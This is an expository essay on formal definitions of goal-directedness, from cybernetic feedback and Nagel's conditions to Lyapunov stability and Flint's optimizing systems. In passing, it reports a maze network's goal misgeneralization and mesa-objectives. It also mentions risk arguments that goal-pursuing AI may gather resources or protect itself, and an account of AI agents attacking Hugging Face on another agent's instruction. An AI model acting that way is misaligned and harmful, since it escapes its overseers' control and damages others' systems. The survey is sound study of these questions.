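# Goal-directedness in machine systems: formal definitions and their relation to agency in AI safety

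## Goals, systems and what a definition has to settle

Goal-directedness is the property of behaving so as to bring about some outcome, or the degree to which something behaves that way. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and control engineers have worked with the idea, and AI researchers now apply it to software. However, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that no established method exists for reliably attributing goals to such systems.

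Four cases show the difficulty. A stone falls to the ground. A thermostat switches a heater on when the room is colder than the temperature someone has set, and off when the room is warm enough. A mouse in the middle of a small grid notices cheese on one side and walks towards it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses this mouse as its standard example, with the cheese equally likely to be on the left or right. A language-model agent, a program in which a large language model chooses the actions, receives a task in words and works on it. Arghal and colleagues gave such an agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a text map of a grid with walls and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time.

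Most people would call the mouse goal-directed and the stone not. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a decent reason for excluding the stone. Anyone who says the stone "wants" to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, while Newton's laws give the path directly. The thermostat is harder to classify. The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that even thermostats "can be said to have beliefs", though he thought such talk most useful for machines whose structure we hardly know. *Agents and Devices* follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating the thermostat as a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the set point" are about equally short descriptions of it. With the language-model agent, people disagree about whether the goal belongs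 to the software or to its operator. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes an old habit of saying that software has no goals and that the goal is the human operator's. Levine accepts this for calculators and compilers, but observes that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

Intuition fails here because several features that occur together in an animal can occur separately in machines. The mouse usually gets to the cheese, would turn round if the cheese moved, and presumably has something in its brain that tracks where the cheese is. The stone reaches the ground just as dependably but has neither of the other two features. The thermostat compensates for an open window but has no internal representation of the room. A good result isn't enough to show that a system has a goal, either. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues,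 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe and so reduces the flow of water as well as any valve.

Researchers in AI safety want something firmer than intuition for judging whether a system pursues goals, because many arguments about risk assume that it does. These arguments hold that a system that competently pursues a goal may do harm in circumstances its designers never considered, and may gather resources or protect itself to achieve that goal. Applying such an argument to a particular system requires knowing whether the system pursues a goal in this way. Some researchers propose building AI that is deliberately not an agent, and they also need a way to tell whether they have succeeded. A system's goal cannot always be traced to a human operator. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and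 by Levine's account the goal of the attack came from another AI agent, not a human.

### The basic apparatus

The *state* of a system is what one must know about it at a given moment to work out what can happen next, and its *dynamics* are the rule for getting from one state to the next. For the falling stone, the state is a height *h* and a velocity *v*, and the dynamics involve no choice. After a short time Δ*t*, the height is roughly *h* + *v*Δ*t* and the velocity is *v* − *g*Δ*t*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity.

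A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses its next action from what it has observed, and the rule may be random. Researchers write π(*a* | *s*) for the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a thermostat with a target of 70°F, for which π(on | *s*) is 1 if the temperature *s* is below 70 and 0 otherwise. A mouse that walks towards the cheese eight times in ten, whichever side the cheese is on, has a random policy. More complex policies depend on the whole history of observations and actions, as in a language-model agent that keeps a record of its earlier steps. Having a policy does not show that a system has goals, since a machine that picks each move by tossing a coin also has a policy.

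The thermostat turns the heater on or off according to the temperature it measures, and the heater changes that temperature, so controller and room form a *closed loop*. A timer that runs the heater from six to eight every morning, whatever the weather, does not close the loop. The same contrast separates language-model agents from plain language models. A model that answers one question and stops gets no feedback on the effect of its answer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent as a model with surrounding software, a harness and a scaffold, that keeps it running in a loop and gives it tools. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, uses the closed loop to distinguish agents from single model calls and fixed scripts, a standard the thermostat at least partly meets.

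A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a model of step-by-step choice in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the grid of Arghal and colleagues, the state is the agent's square and the actions are up, down, left and right. A move into an open square succeeds, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. How the agent reached its square does not affect what it can do next. If the grid had a locked door and a key elsewhere, the state would also have to record whether the agent holds the key. When the agent cannot see the full state, as when a mouse smells the direction of the cheese without knowing the cheese's location, the model becomes a partially observable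 MDP.

A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes more preferred, and the *expected utility* of an action is the average of those numbers weighted by probability. Kenton and colleagues give a small case with three squares in a row, a mouse in the middle and ice on the floor. The mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Utility is 1 for getting the cheese and 0 otherwise, so:

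- going right has expected utility 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70;
- going left has expected utility 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30.

A policy that maximises expected utility therefore goes right. If the cheese were on the left nine times in ten, the two figures would swap. The calculation identifies the better move but does not show whether the mouse performs a similar calculation.

### Intended, trained, produced and represented goals

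A machine's "goal" can mean the outcome its designer intended, the objective used to score it during training, the outcome its behaviour tends to produce, or something inside it that represents a target and steers its actions. These can all differ, as one much-studied neural network illustrates.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to steer a mouse through computer-generated mazes. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that its actions earn more reward. They wanted the mouse to reach the cheese and rewarded the network when it did, so the training objective matched their intention. But in the training mazes, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and navigated competently to the corner.

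The outcome was less uniform than that. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network from the same line of work, trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right five-by-five region. The researchers tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. The mouse reached the cheese in roughly 71% of them, and its distance from the cheese at the split helped predict which route it took. Of 128 channels (grids of numbers) about halfway through the network, eleven tracked the position of the cheese, and raising a single number in one of them often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze. The network therefore contains a record of the cheese's position that influences where the mouse goes, even though the mouse regularly walks away from the cheese. Neither the reward nor the mouse's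 route would have revealed this record, and whether it amounts to a goal is a further question.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of objective. The base objective is the criterion used in training. The behavioural objective is the one that an ideal observer would infer from what the system does. If the trained system itself searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on some criterion, that criterion is its mesa-objective; a system that does no such search has none. A simple example from the paper is a bottle cap, which keeps water in because someone designed it to, though nothing inside the cap is optimising for that.

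Langosco and colleagues use "intended objective" to mean the training reward itself. This is harmless in their maze but not in general, because designers often cannot score what they actually want. Levine describes a content recommender that is meant to benefit its users but is scored by the time they spend on the platform, so material that leaves people angry or addicted can score very well.

The other running cases differ in how many candidates they have for the goal. The thermostat has three. The householder wants to be comfortable, the device keeps the air near its sensor at about the set point (perhaps while the bedroom freezes), and the position of a dial represents the set point inside the device. It has no training objective because it was never trained. The stone has an outcome that it tends to produce and nothing else on the list. A language-model agent has many candidates. Its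 underlying model first learned to predict the next word or word-fragment of a text, which nobody would call the goal of an agent that books flights, and later stages of training rewarded other things. The developer's intentions and the user's latest instruction are also candidates.

### What a definition must answer

A definition of goal-directedness has to settle what counts as the system, which goal it has, what alternative that goal is compared with, whether goal-directedness comes in degrees, and what we can infer about the system's behaviour in new conditions.

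Orseau and colleagues assume a clearly identified system with inputs and outputs. That is reasonable in a formal paper, but the choice of boundary can determine whether a system counts as an agent. Under the definition of Kenton and colleagues, a thermostat alone is not an agent, but a thermostat together with the people who designed it is. For language models, the boundary is disputed. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues against assuming that a bare model's answers to questions reveal how an agent built on it will behave, since the agent receives longer and more complicated input through its scaffold. Whether one can infer the agent's behavior from those answers is still an open empirical question. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we converse with a virtual entity bound to one conversation's memory, rather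 than with the model or the hardware, and that this entity has "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Others ask about the character that a model plays. Keeling and Street (2026) report the philosopher Jonathan Birch's objection that several models may take part in simulating one character within a single conversation, which leaves no continuous mind for the beliefs and desires to belong to. Whatever one's view on minds, a goal correctly attributed to the system in one conversation may not be a goal of the underlying model, which also runs many other conversations.

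Even when the system is fixed, its behaviour can fit many goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that walks to a piece of cheese. The mouse may want that piece or any cheese, and it may want to eat the cheese now or to be rid of hunger. Its beliefs add more possibilities. If it goes left, it may be seeking cheese that it believes is on the left or avoiding cheese that it believes is on the right. As Levine notes, the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a goal with a model of the world. An objective can even be constructed to fit any system. Hubinger and colleagues describe one that is worth 1 if the system does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise, on which a bottle cap scores perfectly. A definition must therefore restrict the candidate goals. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from problems of this kind that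 goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure, only a sign of how well a formal model fits a system. That seems too strong an inference from the ambiguity alone, because once someone has chosen a list of candidate goals, how well each predicts the behaviour can be a definite matter, even though the choice of list remains theirs.

Definitions also differ in the comparison they make. MacDermott and colleagues compare the mouse with one that moves at random. Orseau and colleagues compare a description in terms of goals with one that maps inputs directly to outputs, and Kenton and colleagues ask what the system would do if its actions had different consequences. The choice matters a great deal in unusual cases. If the cheese is removed from the grid, as in Rajcic and Søgaard's example, every route is equally good, so random wandering looks the same as optimal pursuit of cheese. The same is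 true of a stone in the grid that cannot move at all. The rock in the pipe seems goal-directed when compared with a rock of random size, but it fails the test of changed consequences because it stays the same size when someone widens the pipe.

Levine treats agency as a matter of degree, with a thermostat low on the scale, a chess engine higher and a human being higher still, and asks what increases along that scale. MacDermott and colleagues propose a numerical measure, whereas the test of Kenton and colleagues gives a yes or no answer. A numerical measure has to be kept separate from skill. The agent studied by Arghal and colleagues chose fewer optimal moves as the grids got larger and had more walls. It may have pursued the goal less strongly, but it could equally have had the same goal in a harder maze, and the researchers warn that consistent failure may reflect lack of ability.

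People attribute goals to systems largely to predict what they will do in new conditions, which is also where these attributions most often go wrong. "It is after the cheese" described the maze network's behaviour until the cheese moved. Arghal and colleagues found no significant change in their agent's performance when they rotated or mirrored the grid, or swapped the start with the goal. But when they added a key that opened nothing, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. A definition therefore has to specify the range of changes across which the goal should hold. Levine's test for the thermostat is to connect its output to an air conditioner instead of the heater. When the temperature drops, the thermostat then turns on the air conditioner and makes the room colder.

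## Goal-directedness as negative feedback

A thermostat that turns on a heater when a room is too cold reduces the error in temperature, an arrangement engineers call negative feedback. If it turned on an air conditioner instead, it would increase the error. The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow based a definition of purpose on negative feedback in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). The essay grew out of wartime work. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it.

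### From behaviour to error correction

Rosenblueth and colleagues examine an object's inputs and outputs and ignore its internal structure. They define behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. This definition covers nearly everything, so they divide behaviour into successively narrower classes.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first classifies behaviour by the source of its energy. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for what it does, as a torpedo with its own motor does. It is passive if the energy comes straight from the input, as with a thrown stone, or stays outside the object, as with a soaring bird.

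Active behaviour is either random or purposeful. It is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the object "reaches a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A roulette wheel is designed to behave without purpose. A clock serves its owner's purposes, but its hands do not move towards any final condition. A gunner may fire at a target or at random, so hitting the target is the gunner's goal and not intrinsic to the gun. A torpedo that seeks its target does have an intrinsic purpose.

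Purposeful behaviour has feedback if signals from the goal modify it while it is under way. A frog strikes at a fly too fast for its eyes to correct the movement, so the strike is purposeful but has no feedback. A homing torpedo has feedback because it picks up the sound of the ship throughout its run and steers by it. If the ship lies at bearing β and the torpedo is heading in direction θ, the error is *e* = β − θ. At each step the rudder turns the torpedo by *ke*, where *k* is a constant. If the ship is far away and hardly moving, the next error is (1 − *k*)*e*. With *k* = 0.5, an error of 20° falls to 10°, then 5°, and the torpedo lines up with the ship.

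The last division concerns prediction. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat runs towards where the mouse will be. Similarly, a torpedo makes a prediction if it aims ahead of the ship rather than at the present source of the noise. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires a second-order prediction, because the thrower must predict the paths of both the target and the stone.

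The word "teleological" traditionally describes explanations by purpose. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve it for purposeful behaviour controlled by the error, which is the difference between the object's present state and the final state interpreted as its purpose. This removed an old worry that purposes require a later event to cause an earlier one. A torpedo that steers by sound, for example, turns because of sound that has already reached it.

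Feedback of this kind does not guarantee success. If *k* is 2.5 in the torpedo's steering rule, an error of 20° becomes −30°, then 45°, and the torpedo swings more and more widely until it misses. The essay compares such a machine to a patient with cerebellar disease, whose hand shakes more violently as a glass of water nears the mouth. According to Rosenblueth and colleagues, the feedback has then become positive at some frequencies of oscillation. This leaves it unclear whether the machine still counts as teleological, although the patient is surely still trying to drink.

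### How much the definition lets in

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the definition was far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that a static object "behaves" if the things around it move. He also complained that the essay never explains "correlation", which he took to mean only that two things have some mutual relationship. On that reading, almost any process ends in a correlation with something.

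A car with a jammed accelerator illustrates the problem. It supplies its own energy and hits a tree, which puts it in a definite spatial relation to another object, so an observer could interpret its path as directed at the tree. Taylor therefore seems right about the broad class of purposeful behaviour, and Rosenblueth and colleagues had partly conceded the point by calling their definition "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless". The narrower class, behaviour controlled by error, is easier to defend because it includes the torpedo, which turns when the ship moves, but excludes the car, which would not turn if someone moved the tree before the crash.

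Even the concept of negative feedback can apply very widely, however. Taylor paraphrases it as the effects of an object's behaviour acting back on the object to oppose whatever it is doing. A pendulum fits this description, since gravity pulls it harder towards the bottom the further it swings out. The 1943 scheme excludes the pendulum only through its division by energy. That division is in the wrong place, because it would also exclude a glider whose autopilot steers it to an airfield, and would arguably include a pendulum hanging over a battery-powered magnet.

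Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in the original essay. One of their examples, reproduced in the book *The Things We Do*, is a car that follows a man and is driven by either a human being or a mechanism. The example is a good answer to the view that purposeful behaviour requires a human mind, but it doesn't address the pendulum.

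### The cat at the empty mousehole

Defining goal-directedness as negative feedback faces the problem of the missing goal-object, which Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, trace to the philosopher Israel Scheffler. A homing torpedo steers by the sound of a ship, but a cat can wait at an empty mousehole with no mouse to guide it. People have also searched for the philosopher's stone and the Holy Grail, which cannot send signals because they do not exist.

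Part of the difficulty comes from the phrase "signals from the goal". A thermostat set to 20°C compares a measurement with that set point. Nothing in the room has to be at 20°C, so the thermostat gets no signals from its goal. If the error is the difference between the present state and some specified final state, the goal need not exist anywhere in the world. But something has to specify it, presumably something in the brain in the cat's case. Some philosophers accept this and require every goal-directed system to contain a representation of its goal. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, doubts that very simple systems literally have representations. A thermostat's dial may count as one, but a definition that relies on the dial is no longer about inputs and outputs alone.

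The alternative is to ask what the cat would do if a mouse came out. It would chase the mouse, and this is true even if no mouse ever comes. Scheffler's own use of the cat counts against this proposal, because the cat would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, so its crouching fits at least two goals. The same problem arises for a torpedo circling in an empty sea, which would follow a decoy that made the right noise as readily as a ship.

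The proposal also excludes some behaviour that is goal-directed. Tugby imagines that the cat is waiting to catch a mouse, but its owner would offer it salmon the moment one appeared. The cat's waiting is directed at catching a mouse, yet it would not catch one. Adding "unless something gets in the way" makes the definition trivial, since any outcome would occur unless something stopped it. Listing the possible obstacles instead might never end. Tugby suspects that no definition of this kind will work, and explores the idea that goal-directedness is a real property that cannot be reduced to facts about what a system would do.

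The problem is milder for a machine because its testers can choose a range of conditions in advance and count how often it reaches the target, though they still have to include decoys.

### Sommerhoff's directive correlation

Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) offered a definition that needs no continuous signal from the goal. Wallenmaier (1973), in *An Explication of the Physiological Concept of Function*, quotes it in full. It involves three times. At *t*₀ there is a common cause, which Sommerhoff calls the coenetic variable. At *t*₁ there are a response *R* and some surrounding circumstances *E*, and at *t*₂ there is a goal *G*. The response is directively correlated with the circumstances, with respect to *G*, if the common cause has a set of possible values such that:

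- any variation of the common cause within that set changes both *R* and *E*;
- the resulting values of *R* and *E* form matching pairs, and all the matching pairs, but no others, lead to *G*.

If *r* and *e* are written as functions of the common cause *c*, the second clause is that *r*(*c*) and *e*(*c*′) together produce *G* exactly when *c* = *c*′. Suppose a ship is to port, dead ahead or to starboard when the torpedo first picks up its sound. That position affects both where the ship will be a little later and which way the torpedo turns. Three of the nine possible combinations of turn and later position result in a hit, and the homing mechanism produces only those three. A torpedo that always runs straight will sometimes hit, but its course does not vary with the common cause, so it fails the first clause.

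Under this definition, the frog counts as goal-directed, as does the torpedo, because the fly's position before the strike affects both where the fly will be and where the tongue goes. The definition also covers regulation. Hot weather warms the body and increases sweating, and the two effects together keep the internal temperature normal. The cat at the empty hole is still a problem, because the matching pairs have to bring about the goal, and they cannot do so where there is nothing to catch.

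Wallenmaier objects that the definition assumes the response always works, although hormones and nerves are less reliable than that, and that it treats a system that copes with two kinds of disturbance as equal to one that copes with twenty-five. He proposes measuring what fraction of the variation in the disturbances still gets through when the controller is operating. If a quarter gets through, the controller is 75% efficient. He then multiplies the efficiency by the amount of variation that reaches the controller, so a system scores higher if it handles a wider range of disturbances. He excludes thermos flasks and turtle shells because they keep conditions steady by blocking disturbances rather than compensating for them.

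### Nagel's conditions and the pendulum

Ernest Nagel built on Sommerhoff's work in *The Structure of Science* (1961), and his version became the standard one in philosophy. Two of his conditions describe behaviour. A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it can reach that outcome from different starting positions or by different paths. It is *persistent* if it compensates, within limits, for internal or external changes that threaten to prevent the outcome. A homing torpedo is plastic because it can find the ship from the south or the west, and persistent because it returns to its course after a pod of whales has drawn it away.

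Plasticity alone is a weak requirement. Lee and McShea note that something wandering at random in one or two dimensions will eventually reach any given place, unless boundaries or repelling forces prevent it. A pendulum reaches its end state more reliably, coming to rest at the bottom from either side and returning there after a gust of wind. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau calls the task of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem, where an equilibrium is a state a system settles into.

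Nagel added a third condition, *independence*, to rule out the pendulum. Within certain limits, the value of one controlling variable at a given moment must be compatible with any value of the others at that moment.

1. Let the bob have mass *m* and hang at an angle θ from the vertical. The displacement θ is the deflection that the system has to correct.
2. The force that pulls the bob back along its arc is *mg* sin θ.
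3. Once θ has a value, the laws of nature allow only one value for that force. A bob at 10° cannot have the restoring force that belongs to 20°.
4. The deflection and the correction are therefore not independent, and the pendulum is not goal-directed.

Nagel contrasts this with a steam engine and its Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as the engine speeds up and reduce the steam supply. With the governor disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, but connecting it makes speed and spread depend on each other, just as θ and the restoring force do. A strict reading of the condition would exclude the governor too, so Nagel revised the condition to require that the variables be independent apart from the balance that the system itself brings about.

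Bedau works through this revision and several other readings of the condition, and finds a counterexample to each.

| What the condition requires | Bedau's counterexample |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables affect the system | A pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature passes |
| At least two independent forces restore the system | A pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet passes |
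| The independent restoring forces also work in coordination | Kidneys and muscles regulate the water in the blood, but fail because each responds only to the blood |
| Deflecting forces are independent of restoring forces | The same regulation of the blood fails, because its corrections match the disturbances |
| They are independent apart from the balance that the system brings about | A marble in a bowl passes, because smashing the bowl destroys the balance |
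| The link from deflection to restoration is not simple and direct | An absurdly elaborate pendulum passes, with a length that depends on traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge |

The marble is the important case because it targets Nagel's revised condition, but it is not quite parallel to the governor. A disconnected governor still has arms that can spread more or less, so one can observe every combination of spread and engine speed. Smashing the bowl leaves no separate correcting part to compare with the marble. A stricter condition would require the correcting part to have a state of its own that varies with the deflection only because the parts are connected. The governor's arms and a thermostat's switch meet this condition. The pendulum has no such part, and the magnet under the steel bob has a constant strength wherever the bob is. So Nagel's revised condition does not exclude every pendulum,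 but this stricter version may. Its drawback is that one has to look inside the system and decide what its parts are.

Bedau, by contrast, thinks that no added complexity will make a pendulum goal-directed, and that the missing ingredient is value. A marble rolling in a bowl benefits nothing, but if an animal had an organ built that way and used it to keep its balance, the organ would be part of a goal-directed system. This account fits woodpeckers and steam engines well, but not machines that go wrong. The maze network that ran to the corner instead of the cheese benefited nobody. A definition that requires a benefit excludes such cases, even though people who had to predict the network's route needed to know what it was heading for.

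### Who sets the set point

A feedback loop compares a measurement with a target value, which in engineering a person usually supplies. When a driver presses the cruise control button at 65 miles per hour, *The Things We Do* says, that speed "somehow becomes the system's goal or purpose". The cruise control subtracts the measured speed from 65 and opens the throttle if the result is positive, but it cannot choose a different target.

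William Powers argued that in living things the set point comes from inside the organism. His perceptual control theory, set out in the papers collected in *Living Control Systems* (1989), treats an organism as a hierarchy of feedback loops that control what it perceives. When a driver keeps a car in its lane on a windy day, the hands move constantly while the car's perceived position hardly changes. Perceived position is the controlled quantity, and the hands move as needed to keep it steady. A higher loop, perhaps one for getting to work, provides the set point for this loop, which in turn adjusts the set points of lower loops that control the arms.

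The theory implies that we can test whether a system controls a quantity by disturbing that quantity and seeing whether the system's actions cancel the disturbance. This test can distinguish some goals that produce the same behaviour under ordinary conditions. For example, if someone tows a loudspeaker away from a silent ship and a torpedo follows the loudspeaker, the torpedo was steering by the noise.

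Both organisms and machines can generate set points internally, so this ability does not neatly separate them. In many autopilots, the pilot chooses only the altitude, and the loop that holds it sets the target for another loop that controls the aircraft's pitch. An organism's highest set points were themselves shaped by its evolution and upbringing. Whether a goal belongs to a machine therefore depends partly on where the goal came from and partly on what now keeps the machine directed toward it. The source and the mechanism can be separate, as when a pilot chooses the altitude and the autopilot maintains it.

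Under the negative-feedback definition, whether a machine has a goal depends only on what keeps it on course. Tugby explains that theorists in this tradition treat a designer's intentions as neither necessary nor sufficient. A system that came together by accident could have a goal, and Rosenblueth and Wiener allowed that a weapon might pursue innocent people against its designer's wishes. By this standard, the torpedo has its own goal of hitting the ship, whereas the gun has only the gunner's. This distinction is useful for prediction, because the torpedo will keep following the ship after the crew that launched it has changed its mind. But the torpedo's goal is its own only in a weak sense. Nothing in a cruise control chooses its speed or resists when the driver picks another, so negative feedback alone doesn't show that a machine will defend its goal against change.

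### Field theory

The biologist Daniel McShea, who has written on goal-directedness with Gunnar Babcock, puts the source of direction outside the system. In Lee and McShea's summary of his theory, a goal-directed entity moves within a larger "field", made up of all the external conditions that affect its pursuit of the goal. For a bacterium swimming towards food, the field is the chemical gradient around the food. For someone feeling along a wall for a light switch in the dark, it is the shape of the wall, and for the torpedo, it is sound. The field extends well beyond the entity, so it can redirect an entity that strays, which accounts for persistence, and direct it from many starting points, which accounts for plasticity. The seeker of the Holy Grail remains a hard case for the theory, because the relevant field would have to be somewhere other than around the Grail.

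McShea treats the theory as a description of how such systems work, without claiming to give necessary and sufficient conditions. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, warn against the urge to sort things into two classes when little depends on it. Lee and McShea measure goal-directedness as a matter of degree. They score persistence by how much more likely than chance an entity is to move towards the goal, and plasticity by comparing the length of its path with that of a perfectly goal-directed entity starting from the same distance. They applied both measures to bacteria following a chemical gradient and to a person following a heat gradient, and found the two properties partly independent.

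The standard objection to behavioural definitions, that they include too much, also applies to field theory. Gravity and the sides of a bowl surround a marble and direct it to the bottom from any starting point, so together they look like a field. A marble in thick oil would score higher on persistence than a bacterium, because it moves towards the bottom every time, whereas a bacterium often swims the wrong way. The marble therefore can't be dismissed as goal-directed only to a small degree. Lee and McShea avoid this result by applying their measures only to systems that people already agree are goal-directed, and they say that the scores cannot identify such systems.

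## Goals as stable states

Definitions based on stability identify a system's goal with the state, or set of states, that the system settles into and returns to after a push. Their model case is a marble that always ends up at the bottom of its bowl, which is an awkward case for definitions based on negative feedback. Finding a goal of this kind requires only the system's dynamics, without any dial, sensor or signal.

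### Equilibrium, stability and attraction

Suppose a system has state *x* and its dynamics are d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*), so that *f* gives the rate of change in each state. An *equilibrium* is a state *q* with *f*(*q*) = 0. A system that starts exactly there stays there, which is true of a pencil balanced on its point as well as a pencil lying flat. The following terms, two of which go back to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, describe what happens to a system that starts somewhere else:

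- *q* is *Lyapunov stable* if for every distance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that any path starting within δ of *q* stays within ε of it for ever.
- *q* is *asymptotically stable* if it is Lyapunov stable and every path that starts close enough to *q* also converges to it.
- The *basin of attraction* of *q* is the set of all starting states from which the system converges to *q*.

A pencil balanced on its tip is not even Lyapunov stable. A frictionless pendulum hanging straight down is Lyapunov stable because a small push produces only a small swing, but that swing never dies away. Friction makes the pendulum asymptotically stable, because the swing then shrinks until the pendulum settles back to hanging straight down.

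A system can converge to a state that isn't stable. A toy train that can only run clockwise round a circular track, and slows to a halt as it reaches the station, will end up at the station from any point on the track. But if someone nudges it slightly past the station, it goes all the way round before it returns, so the station is not a stable state.

A system can also settle into a set of states. If a thermostat turns the heater on at 19°C and off at 21°C, the room's temperature keeps rising and falling between those values. The lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001) define the basin of a closed set *A* as the starting points from which the system eventually enters and stays in any given neighbourhood of *A*, however small. One system may have several such sets, and Weisstein's *Basin of Attraction* defines each basin as belonging to one attractor. A bowl with two hollows, for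 example, has two basins with a ridge between them.

The usual way to prove stability is to find a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity *V* that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and falls along every path. For a marble in a bowl of thick oil, *V* can be the marble's height above the bottom of the bowl. Because *V* never rises, a system that starts where *V* is low can't reach a place where *V* is high, so it stays near the equilibrium. The system also converges, because *V* keeps falling until the system reaches the equilibrium. This method doesn't require solving the equations of motion, but there is no general recipe for finding *V*.

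### A heated room

A room at temperature *T* loses heat at a rate of 0.1 per hour times the difference between *T* and the outside temperature, which is 0°C. Its heater is proportional, meaning that its output depends on the size of the error, which is the gap between *T* and a set point of 20°C. The heater adds 0.4 per hour times this error.

1. The temperature changes at the rate d*T*/d*t* = 0.4(20 − *T*) − 0.1*T* = 8 − 0.5*T*.
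2. This is zero at *T* = 16, the only equilibrium. At 16°C the heater adds 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 degrees per hour, and the room loses 0.1 × 16 = 1.6 degrees per hour.
3. Let *x* = *T* − 16 be the deviation from equilibrium. Then d*x*/d*t* = −0.5*x*, so *x* shrinks in proportion to e^(−0.5*t*) and halves every ln 2 / 0.5 ≈ 1.4 hours. A room that has cooled to 8°C is at 12°C after 1.4 hours, 14°C after 2.8 hours and 15°C after 4.2 hours.
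4. Let *V* = (*T* − 16)². Then d*V*/d*t* = 2*x* × (−0.5*x*) = −*V*, which is negative everywhere except at 16°C. So *V* is a Lyapunov function, and every temperature is in the basin.

In the equation, the heater acts as a cooler when the room is above 20°C. A real heater would switch off, and the room would still cool towards 16°C, but more slowly.

The room never settles at its set point because a proportional heater produces heat only while the room is below that temperature. The two families of definition therefore give the room different goals. Under the feedback definition the goal is the set point, 20°C, and under the stability definition it is 16°C, where the room settles. If the room starts at 18°C, it cools to 16°C, and its distance from the set point grows from 2 degrees to 4. The squared distance from 20°C is therefore not a Lyapunov function for this room.

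The better attribution depends on what one wants to predict. Someone deciding whether to wear a jumper needs to know the stable state. But the stable state changes with the weather, from 14°C when it is −10°C outside to 18°C when it is 10°C, while the set point stays the same. To predict the room's temperature through the winter, it is more useful to know the set point and the strength of the heater. A heater with a rate of 1.9 instead of 0.4 would bring the room to 19°C, and engineers can close the remaining gap to the set point with integral control, which also responds to the accumulated past error. Both definitions then give 20°C as the goal.

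The two definitions disagree more seriously when the heater is switched off. The room then cools towards the outside temperature of 0°C, with the difference halving about every 6.9 hours, and the same proof shows that 0°C is asymptotically stable. A pure stability definition therefore implies that the unheated room has the goal of matching the outside temperature, while the feedback definition implies that it has no goal, which seems right.

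A Lyapunov function does not show what a system is trying to reduce, because different functions can serve equally well for the same dynamics. For a room that settles at 16°C, these include (*T* − 16)², (*T* − 16)⁴ and the distance from 16°C. The dynamics determine the room's final temperature, but not which of these quantities it minimises.

### Flint's optimizing systems

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Alex Flint used these ideas to define optimization. An *optimizing system* tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite perturbations. A configuration is an arrangement of everything in the system, including whatever does the optimizing and whatever it works on. Flint's definition depends on whether the system resumes moving towards the target configurations after a perturbation, whereas Eliezer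 Yudkowsky's earlier notion of optimization power depends on how improbable the result is.

One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess *x* and repeatedly moves it downhill on the function (*x*² − 2)², which is zero at the answer. The slope is 4*x*(*x*² − 2). If each step is 0.05 times the slope, a first guess of 1 becomes 1.2, then about 1.334, then 1.393, and approaches 1.414. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the later steps will correct it. Most software can't recover like this. If someone overwrites an important variable in a web server while it handles a request, the server is likely to crash or return something wrong.

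Flint takes the basin to be every number the computer can represent, but that is too large for this function. With the step size above, any guess between 0 and about 2.6 leads to the square root of two. A guess of −1 leads to the negative root, a guess of 0 never moves because the slope there is zero, and a guess of 10 produces larger and larger numbers until the program fails. The example still meets the definition with a smaller basin.

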